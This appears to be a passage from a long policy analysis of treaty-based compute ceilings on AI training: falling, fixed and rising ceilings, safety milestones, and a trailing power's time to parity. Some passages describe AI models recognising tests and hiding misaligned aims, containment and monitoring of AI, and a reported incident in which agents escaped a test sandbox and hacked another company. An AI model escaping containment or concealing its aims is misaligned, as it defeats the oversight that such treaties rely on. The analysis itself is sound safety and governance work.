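If *A* stayed at 1, the ceiling would never have to fall. MIRI's agreement would restrict research to try to keep it there. The restrictions, in Article VIII, cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An agency division would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or allowed under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

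Improvements in training text may account for most of the measured gain in efficiency. The agreement's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data. It leaves out prompting, although the commentary on Article VIII says the ban would need to cover algorithms used while a model is running.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it partly because a falling ceiling eventually fails, and partly because progress is not always steady. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An annual review could come too late for a jump of that size. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need so little compute that it would stay under any ceiling.

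The agreement polices its research ban through interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative approach unnoticed.

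A compute ceiling might slow research by itself, because better algorithms come from experiments and experiments take compute. Barnett, who also co-wrote the agreement, tested this in 2025 by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in all the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many would have fit under various caps.

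Even two strict caps, one equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and one limiting hardware to the equivalent of eight H100s, each excluded only about half of the innovations. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed no full training run. The researchers who introduced the Transformer used one machine with less than a tenth the speed of one H100.

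Barnett's caps are stricter than run ceilings at the same level. They limit all the operations that a researcher may use over some period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, whereas a run ceiling limits each model separately. Under a run ceiling, a laboratory could split its experiments into many small runs and keep more of the innovations. Researchers short of compute would also use it more carefully, for example by stopping unpromising experiments early.

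However, the study counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. It leaves out failed attempts and later work to confirm that the idea worked in larger models, which can take far more compute. It also omits post-training and everything that companies kept secret. Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. If a few inventions account for most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a cap's effect depends mainly on whether it would have stopped those few, and the Transformer was among the innovations that needed the least compute.

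Experiments are also using more compute. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if the trend continued. A cap might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. But the trend reflects what researchers chose to use when compute was plentiful, and they may need much less. Barnett concludes that caps would have to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions. His results support MIRI's view that a ceiling alone won't keep *A* constant, but they don't show that a research ban would.

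*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a milder limit, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making AI models more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company reduces the capped share from 64% to 19% and uses more of its compute for serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They expect this delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

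AI systems that do research make *A* harder to control. MIRI's agreement lets people keep running existing models, which Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. Pachocki now warns that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. If he is right, inspectors would have to check what existing models are being used for as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues consider checking use much harder than checking training and are unsure how well it could be done.

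### The practical floor

Suppose that research continues and the parties lower the ceiling as the formula requires. The time it takes to fall from 10^24 FLOP to some lower level *L* is

*t* = ln(10^24 / *L*) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. The table below uses three of the rates from the literature. The last column follows Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their maximum speed.

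| Ceiling in FLOP | Reached at 3x a year | At 6x | At 16x | Time for 16 H100s to train up to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months | 73 days |
| 10^22 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 7 days |
| 10^21 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 18 hours |
| 10^20 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2 hours |

MIRI's agreement allows clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster would need two years to reach the ceiling in force at signing, which is slow enough to discourage most people. Once the ceiling has fallen to 10^22 FLOP, the same cluster can reach it in a week.

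For an illegal training run on a permitted cluster to keep taking two years, the parties would have to shrink the permitted cluster as they lower the ceiling. The limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years if algorithms improve 3x a year, a year and a half at 6x, or one year at 16x. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. MIRI already doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters of sixteen.

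A ban at 10^22 FLOP would not immediately affect people at home. One H100 would take about four months to reach that threshold, and *MIRI's Summary* rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a home computer would take one to three years. At 10^21 FLOP, a home computer would take five weeks to four months, and people could break the law with a hobby project.

The reporting rule would reach them sooner. MIRI sets its monitored threshold at a hundredth of the ceiling, so once the ban fell to 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to report runs above 10^20. A single H100 can do that in little more than a day, and a home computer in four to twelve days. Under the agreement as written, each of these runs would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The parties could instead keep the monitored threshold at 10^22, but that would leave no band between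 the threshold and the ceiling in which to measure *A*.

Price would be less and less of an obstacle. A run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000, a hundredth of the price of a run at the original ceiling. Barnett cites an estimate that computing performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to roughly $3,000 after 4.2 years, although MIRI's restrictions on chip research are meant to prevent such improvement.

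Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, but are certain that doing so would not be morally desirable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, similarly predicts that compute-based control will become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

How soon that happens depends on how much compute a dangerous model would need when the treaty is signed. If it would need 10^27 FLOP with the algorithms of that time, and algorithms improved 3x a year, the compute needed would fall to 10^22 after about ten and a half years, whether the ceiling started at 10^24 or 10^27. A ceiling that started at 10^24 would itself reach 10^22 after 4.2 years. The parties could then stop lowering it and use up their thousandfold safety margin over the next six years. But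 nobody knows whether that margin exists, so they could not do this with confidence.

*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by a group of researchers in Mint, is more optimistic. The researchers propose to stop making chips that can train new models and to phase out the old ones. They think this pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training efficiency improves. They accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model trained on a single computer, but they are concerned with models well beyond today's best, which they say would take hundreds of thousands of chips months or years to train.

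Restrictions on research could delay the ceiling's fall to its floor even if they only partly worked. If they reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 3x to 1.5x, a ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP would take more than 11 years to reach 10^22 FLOP, instead of 4.2.

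## Ceilings that rise when safety or verification milestones are met

A ceiling that only falls will eventually reach a level nobody can enforce. The ceiling in FLOP is *D*/*A*, so the parties can slow or reverse the fall by raising *D*, the effective compute they will tolerate, if they have good reasons to do so. Proposals for rising ceilings differ mainly in what triggers an increase. The trigger can be a date, a gain in verification (such as inspectors having located a given share of the world's chips), or a result about the AI systems themselves, such as a passed test or an accepted safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

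A date is the easiest trigger to agree on for raising the ceiling, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but AI may be no safer by then. A test or safety case ties the ceiling to evidence about AI, though somebody has to judge that evidence. Better verification shows only whether people are obeying the limit, but it can still justify a higher ceiling, because states that can't see each other's chips have to set the limit low enough to leave room for cheating.

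Suppose China had the 1.12 million chips in Epoch AI's tally, each as fast as an H100, and hid a tenth of them. In a year, the hidden chips could perform about 3.5 x 10^27 FLOP, more than three times Aguirre's limit for a single model. If inspectors reduced the hidden share to 1.5%, a secret project could perform only about 5 x 10^26 FLOP in a year. The parties could then accept a higher legal ceiling with less fear that a cheat would overtake those who complied. A milestone that set a maximum number of missing chips would be fairer than one stated as a percentage, because the United States has many more chips than China and could hide far more compute within the same 1.5%.

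### A ceiling that rises every day

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has proposed the purest example of a date trigger. Above his lower "Frontier" threshold, state or international inspectors must oversee a training run while it happens. Above the higher "Horizon" threshold, training is forbidden by default. Both thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that capabilities don't jump when a pause ends.

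Dalrymple gives no rate, but small daily increases compound. A rise of 0.1% a day multiplies the ceiling by 1.44 in a year and by ten in a little over six years. At 0.3% a day, it triples every year. The thresholds count operations, so algorithmic progress would increase the permitted effective compute further. If efficiency also tripled each year and nobody intervened, the permitted effective compute would grow ninefold a year.

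A neutral international board of experts is supposed to intervene when someone discovers a way to use compute more efficiently. The board can lower both thresholds through a very fast but formal vote. This suits a sudden invention like the Transformer better than the gradual improvement of training data, which has no obvious moment for a vote. If the board deadlocks, the ceiling keeps rising, whereas under MIRI's agreement a deadlock would leave it unchanged.

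A developer can also ask to exceed the Horizon threshold. A supermajority of the board must find the case for its safety mechanisms convincing, and the representatives of all the participating states must agree. Approval exempts only that run and does not raise the ceiling for anyone else. Safety evidence can also count against a developer. In the monitored band, a fixed share of each run's compute goes to evaluations, and inspectors can halt the run if the model seems to be becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, though the developer can appeal.

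### Raising a shared ceiling and then stopping

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario of what the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the United States and China should do. A contributor summarizes the main steps and gives his own opinions of them in the blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

To allow verification, the two governments first trace existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. In the early 2030s, companies start training stronger models in these data centres under a shared ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The governments stop raising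 it in the mid-2030s, when models reach about the level of the best human experts.

The pause is meant to last until somebody solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Huge numbers of expert-level AIs would do most of the research, which might lead to a new kind of AI whose good behaviour people could prove mathematically. In the scenario, the ceiling rises again around 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

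Plan A limits capability, so better algorithms would not loosen its ceiling the way they loosen a ceiling set in FLOP. But regulators would have to predict a model's capability before training, and that difficulty is why MIRI chose to limit compute. The scenario reduces this problem by having regulators steer companies toward improving their models mainly through larger training runs instead of new algorithms, so that capability depends more on compute, which inspectors can measure.

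Delay has costs as well. *Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons to get what the two powers want from the agreement within a decade or two:

- Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than ten years.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on the hardware of a university laboratory.

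All of these dangers could arise before alignment research succeeds. If alignment were still unsolved in the late 2040s, the two governments might have to choose between raising the ceiling before the milestone was met and keeping a ceiling they could no longer enforce, so the plan's indefinite pause would be hard to carry out.

A higher ceiling would also leave both countries with far more chips if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the resulting race could run on ten or a hundred times as much compute as a race without a deal. If that happened, Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new data centres, either with remote kill switches or because the American centres had been built in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. This could reverse the growth in hardware, but everyone would keep what they had learned from AI research, which the plan requires companies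 to publish.

### One exempt laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes raising the ceiling for a single institution, an international laboratory called MAGIC. Only MAGIC could train models above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. The limit for everyone else would fall as algorithms improved.

Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to make equally capable ones that were provably safe. Proof of safety at each level would be the milestone for slowly moving on to stronger models. If they could not meet it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

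This removes competition from the decision, because no rival company can legally move ahead while the laboratory waits. But one laboratory would hold all the permission to advance and do all the work on the most advanced models. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible compromise. They also warn that some safer designs would get the same ability from a smaller system, and that if those methods leaked, people elsewhere could use them to make existing large models much stronger. Such a leak would raise *A* in the formula for the whole world and force down the ceiling outside the laboratory.

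*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several other plans that use a joint laboratory. Tolga Bilge's plan would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for the laboratory and prohibit anyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP. A plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would set its highest limit according to risk and ban anything above that limit until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

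### Permission by default

Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could train above a compute threshold as long as they submitted to audits, but would have to stop if the auditors found an unacceptable risk. A network of government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, test models at intervals during training, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. Member states would enforce any pause, and no international laboratory would be exempt.

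The institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while states must ensure a pause if the institutes determine that it does. This wording does not cover the case where an institute cannot reach either conclusion, which seems the most likely outcome. Scholefield and colleagues themselves stress that nobody knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. The threshold works much like a ceiling with exemptions if doubt is enough to stop a run, but most runs will probably continue if the institutes have to demonstrate danger.

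Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests that would persuade them and the public to act. A MAGIC-style rising ceiling puts the burden on whoever wants to proceed, so the ceiling stays where it is if no one knows whether raising it is safe.

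Aguirre's plan also includes safety cases, but they would reduce a developer's liability rather than raise the plan's compute caps. Aguirre would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even if they were not at fault. A developer could qualify for a "safe harbor", where ordinary negligence liability applies instead, by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or small, or that it came with sufficient guarantees of safety and control. The caps on training and running models would still apply. Aguirre describes them as "adjustable as appropriate" but gives no test for adjusting them.

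A company that did a training run ten times over the cap would still be breaking the law, even if it had an excellent safety case. This is frustrating for the company, but it limits the damage if the people who accept a safety case are wrong.

| Design | What evidence of safety can do | What happens if the decision-makers can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Exempt a single run from the ban | The ceiling rises every day anyway |
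| Plan A | End the pause at expert level | The shared ceiling presumably stays put |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Let one laboratory build stronger models | The laboratory waits |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Let a monitored run continue | Unclear |
| Aguirre | Reduce a developer's liability | The caps stay and strict liability applies |

### What could count as a milestone

A milestone can work between rivals only if they write it down before they know the result, each can repeat the check, and there is a result that both would accept as failure. Otherwise, a government that wants a higher ceiling can keep revising its argument until the other side gives in.

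| Possible milestone | Can the parties specify it in advance? | Can a rival repeat it? | Can it clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if the parties fix a pass mark |
| Safety case | They can fix the acceptable risk, but not the argument | Only in part | Only if reviewers can reject it |
| Interpretability test | For flaws planted on purpose | Yes, with new planted flaws | Yes |
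| Mathematical proof | For narrow properties | Yes, by computer | Yes |

Capability evaluations are the most developed of these. Testers give a model tasks related to a danger, such as breaking into computer networks, and record how well it does. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of the tasks can change the score considerably, so the parties would have to agree on the wording, the tools and the number of attempts. They would also have to keep the tests secret from developers, who might otherwise train models to get the desired score.

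Righetti argues that a model that fails one of these tests of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. A model might pass by answering questions about biology, for example, which is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. His example of a more persuasive test is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make bioweapons with a model's help. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and a government would have to find a safe way to run it.

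Tests showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities can justify only a limited number of increases, because a higher ceiling is meant to permit more capable models, and these will eventually have those abilities. Meeting the milestone then requires evidence that the model would not misuse them, or that people could stop it if it tried, which is much harder to test. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. A misaligned model that understood its situation could conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this possibility of hidden failure is a core reason he expects alignment to take years.

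A test measures the model tested, but a higher ceiling permits a model that nobody has trained yet. Raising the ceiling in small steps helps because the next model will then resemble the tested one more closely. Small steps don't help much if developers change the basic design along the way, and Kokotajlo expects several such changes before superintelligence.

### Safety cases and proofs

A safety case can combine tests with other evidence, such as the security of the building. Other industries often require a safety case to show that risk is below a stated number. Scholefield and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Aguirre wants a similar standard for AI, with an estimate of the probability that something will go wrong and a reason to believe that estimate.

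The parties could easily agree on such a number, but supporting it with evidence would be hard. To show by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure per trial is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and they don't if the model behaves differently when tested. Nuclear engineers can build up their estimate from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

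Plan A's safety case for the expert-level pause avoids some of this difficulty because it does not assume the models are well-behaved. It relies mainly on control, keeping an AI contained and supervised even if it tries to escape. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the data centres would have network connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each model and report anything suspicious to people. Teams of humans and AIs would keep attacking the security to find weaknesses.

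A rival could check some of these claims directly. If a model took up one terabyte of storage, inspectors could ensure that stealing it took at least 20 years by limiting outgoing traffic to about 1.6 kilobytes a second. They could measure that limit without knowing anything about the model's aims. But that is only about half a page of text a second, and a data centre that served millions of customers would have to send out far more. Its safety case would then depend on the monitoring, which is harder to measure.

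Control can also fail visibly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, an incident that 80,000 Hours presents as a real example of losing control. A test in which a model tries to escape under realistic conditions would make a good milestone because either side could run it and the result would be hard to dispute. But the result would apply only to models roughly as capable as the one tested, and the contributor to Plan A says that none of these methods would contain a superintelligence.

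Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, might eventually provide more direct evidence. A general promise to "understand" a model is too vague for a treaty, but the parties could test a narrower skill. For example, China could train a hidden aim into some models and not others, and American researchers would have to identify which models had it. The two sides could then swap roles. The test would be repeatable and easy to fail. Its weakness is that a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

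A mathematical proof would be the strongest milestone, since any party could check it by computer. Aguirre gives the example of proving that a human can shut a program down. People can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes that AI will make such proofs possible for much larger programs. Even then, a proof would cover only properties that someone has stated mathematically, and nobody has yet stated "this system will not harm people" in that form.

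A mistake in any of these judgements would be difficult to undo. If the parties raise the ceiling and later discover a flaw in the evidence, lowering it stops new runs but leaves the models that developers trained in the meantime. Aguirre warns that developers who have spent heavily on a system will face enormous pressure to use it. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence for raising a ceiling than for lowering one.

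### Conditions that companies set for themselves

AI companies already use a form of milestone. Scholefield and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI test their models for dangerous abilities and refer to those abilities in their risk policies. These policies show that developers can connect a test result to a decision, but they are weak precedents for a treaty because each company chooses the test, judges the result and can rewrite the policy.

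Outsiders would also struggle to check promises about safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Auditing such a pledge requires knowing which computations count as safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites documents in which Anthropic estimates, from rough labels from a single week, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Anthropic also says it has delayed releases so safety measures could keep up, but it plans its compute as one pool and does not assess it by individual workload.

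The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would add independent auditors and a board committee at each company to oversee internal controls. As Gan points out, it does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

### What slower capability research buys

Parties that hold the ceiling down until a safety milestone is met are betting that safety research will progress in the meantime. Gan, an economist, built a mathematical model of a related choice. In the model, a single company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting what customers lose and how far the company falls behind schedule.

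The monthly danger in the model is

(*h* + *k* x speed of progress) x e^(-*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having AI at the present level for another month, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is the accumulated safety knowledge. Slower progress gives *S* more time to grow before the most dangerous steps, but it also adds months of exposure to *h* at each level. Slowing down helps only if the first effect is larger.

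Gan assumes a company that starts with half its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from an example by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

The table shows the lowest risk Gan found under each of three limits on the share of service customers may lose over those 18 months. The range in the last column depends on how much of the compute used for capability research can serve customers once that research is finished.

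| Limit on lost services | Risk if only customers give up compute | Risk if capability research may slow down too |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 50% to 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 28% to 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 15% to 21% |

Under the smallest limit on losses, moving compute from customers to safety research early on achieves almost all of the risk reduction. Also slowing capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Slowing it matters much more when the regulator is willing to impose larger losses, because there is then little customer compute left to move. Even then, no stage of progress is delayed by more than about five months.

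The balance also depends on how much compute capability research uses at the start. In Gan's model, if that research uses more than 64% of the company's compute, the company loses less by slowing it to free compute for safety, even with the smallest limit. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

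These results can't show that a pause works, because Gan assumed that it does. He set the productivity of safety research in the model so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumed, slowing capability research without adding safety compute would increase the risk, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge. This could happen if the parties chose a safety milestone that researchers had little idea how to reach.

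The model also has no second country, and represents a rival only as a rule that no stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late. Its regulator changes how a company divides its compute, whereas a ceiling would stop the company from training any model above a certain size.

The most important assumption for Plan A is that the danger disappears at the end of the 18 months, once AI outperforms the top experts. The main results assume this on the theory that such systems, if still under control, can help make their successors safe. Plan A would hold AI at about that level for years while that research was done. When Gan lets the danger continue past that point, a policy with the 11.5% limit leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

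## How a moving ceiling changes a trailing power's time to parity

A ceiling agreed between rivals also affects who is ahead. Without a limit, both countries' training runs keep growing, and the trailing power catches up only if its runs grow faster. Under a common ceiling on run size, the leader has to stop at the limit while the trailing power's runs keep growing toward it. How long the trailing power takes to catch up depends largely on whether the limit stays fixed, falls, or rises.

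Better algorithms help both the leader and the follower. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year. This also applies to the developer with the largest budget, so by the time a follower matches the leader's old performance, the leader has improved too.

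This changes when performance can't rise much further. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders gained almost nothing from further progress, while the cost of matching them kept falling. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such a performance ceiling lets smaller developers catch up. A falling compute ceiling would create a similar limit by law, although they had natural limits in mind. It would cancel the performance effect for a leader already at the ceiling but leave the access effect for a rival below it. A ceiling fixed in FLOP would let the leader keep benefiting from better algorithms.

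### A simple catch-up model

The model below is illustrative. Its round numbers show how the mechanism works and are not a forecast. A power's effective compute *t* years after signing is

effective compute = *A*(*t*) x the smaller of *R*(*t*) and *C*(*t*)

where *R* is the largest run it can afford, *C* is the ceiling, and *A* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since signing. Suppose the leader can run 10^27 FLOP at signing and the trailing power 10^26, and the trailing power's capacity doubles every year. The ceiling starts at 10^27. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year for both powers, and the leader can always afford a run at the ceiling.

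Because *A* is the same for both, it cancels out of the comparison. The trailing power reaches parity in FLOP when its largest affordable run equals the ceiling. If the ceiling is multiplied by *g* each year, that happens when

10^26 x 2^*t* = 10^27 x *g*^*t*, so *t* = ln(10) / ln(2/*g*)

| Ceiling | Years to parity | Largest run at parity, in FLOP | Effective compute at parity, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
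| Falls 3x a year | 1.3 | 2.4 x 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Fixed | 3.3 | 10^27 | 3.8 x 10^28 |
| Rises 1.5x a year | 8.0 | 2.6 x 10^28 | 1.7 x 10^32 |
| Rises 2x a year or faster | Never | – | – |

The trailing power reaches parity fastest under the falling ceiling. The limit falls to a third each year while the trailing power's capacity doubles, so the gap between them shrinks sixfold a year. But the two countries then meet at a much lower level of capability, since neither can train anything stronger than the leader could on signing day.

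If the trailing power's capacity grows by a factor of *k* each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of *k*/*g*, so the trailing power catches up only if its capacity grows faster than the ceiling (*k* > *g*). Under Dalrymple's proposal for a ceiling that rises a little every day, a small difference in the daily rate can decide whether this happens. At 0.1% a day, the trailing power in the model reaches parity after seven years. At 0.19% a day, the ceiling doubles each year and the trailing power never catches up.

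The parties can still let AI become more capable without keeping the trailing power from reaching parity. If efficiency triples and the trailing power's capacity doubles each year, the gap will close as long as *D*, the effective compute the parties will tolerate, grows less than sixfold a year. If they tripled *D* each year, the ceiling would stay at 10^27 FLOP and parity would take 3.3 years.

A trailing power whose compute doubles each year will never catch a leader at a ceiling that also doubles each year, but without the ceiling it could fall further behind. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leader kept up that pace with no ceiling, a tenfold gap would grow to 156-fold after three years. Under the ceiling, it would remain tenfold.

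The next table shows how many years parity takes at different rates of growth in the trailing power's capacity.

| Trailing power's capacity | Ceiling falls 3x a year | Fixed ceiling | Ceiling rises 1.5x a year | Ceiling rises 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not grow | 2.1 | Never | Never | Never |
| Grows 1.5x a year | 1.5 | 5.7 | Never | Never |
| Grows 2x a year | 1.3 | 3.3 | 8.0 | Never |
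| Grows 3x a year | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

Under a falling ceiling, even a country that adds no capacity reaches parity in about two years, because the limit drops to the capacity it already has. A mistaken forecast of China's chip supply would therefore have little effect on its estimated time to parity under a falling ceiling, but under a rising one it could change whether China is expected to catch up at all.

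### A jump after parity

Plan A's joint increases sound even-handed, but a country benefits from a higher ceiling only if it has the chips to use it.

Suppose the ceiling stays at 10^27 FLOP until the trailing power reaches it after 3.3 years, and the parties then raise it to 10^28. If the leader has kept enough spare chips, it can start a run at the new limit immediately. The trailing power can still train with only 10^27 FLOP, so it is ten times behind again and needs another 3.3 years to catch up, or one year for each doubling of the ceiling.

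Raising the ceiling later would reopen a smaller gap if the trailing power kept adding capacity after reaching the old ceiling. A tenfold rise two years after it reached that ceiling would reopen a gap of 1.3 years, and the same rise after 3.3 years would reopen none. But the trailing power would have to build for training runs that were still illegal, without knowing when or whether the parties would allow them.

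Raising the ceiling in smaller steps would also help. Ten increases of 26% compound to a tenfold rise, and each sets the trailing power back by about four months. If the steps came at least four months apart, the trailing power could return to parity before the next one.

### How the assumptions compare with today's gap

The model's tenfold gap is plausible, although the real figure depends on what one compares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of fourteen to one.

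The gap between individual training runs varies even more. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 x 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times the 1.5 x 10^25 used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 x 10^25, used only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI labels all three estimates speculative.

If the ceiling starts at the leader's capacity and the trailing power doubles its capacity every year, a 7-fold gap takes 2.8 years to close under a fixed ceiling, a 14-fold gap takes 3.8 years and a 33-fold gap takes 5.1 years. If the ceiling falls threefold each year, all three gaps close within about two years.

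Past runs may also understate what China could do if its government put one project ahead of everything else. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, the site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months, while Colossus 2 would need ten days. The Huawei site would probably take longer in practice, since Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's. Still, a ceiling of 10^27 might already be within China's reach. The leader's advantage would then be finishing runs sooner, until a higher ceiling let it do larger runs than China could.

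Yearly doubling is harder to defend. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, but that is growth in annual production, not in China's total stock of chips. The 2026 chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought around 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about two million, which Huawei's output would raise by 44% in 2026. To double the total, China would need another 1.1 million from other Chinese makers, legal imports or smuggling.

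Memory could slow the growth further. Advanced AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which implies growth of about 1.6x a year.

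American export policy could quickly change the time to parity. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's stock. The United States therefore has considerable control over *k*, the growth of its rival's capacity, as well as some influence over *g*. It could agree to a slowly rising ceiling and still prevent parity by tightening its export controls.

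### Why the gap in models is smaller

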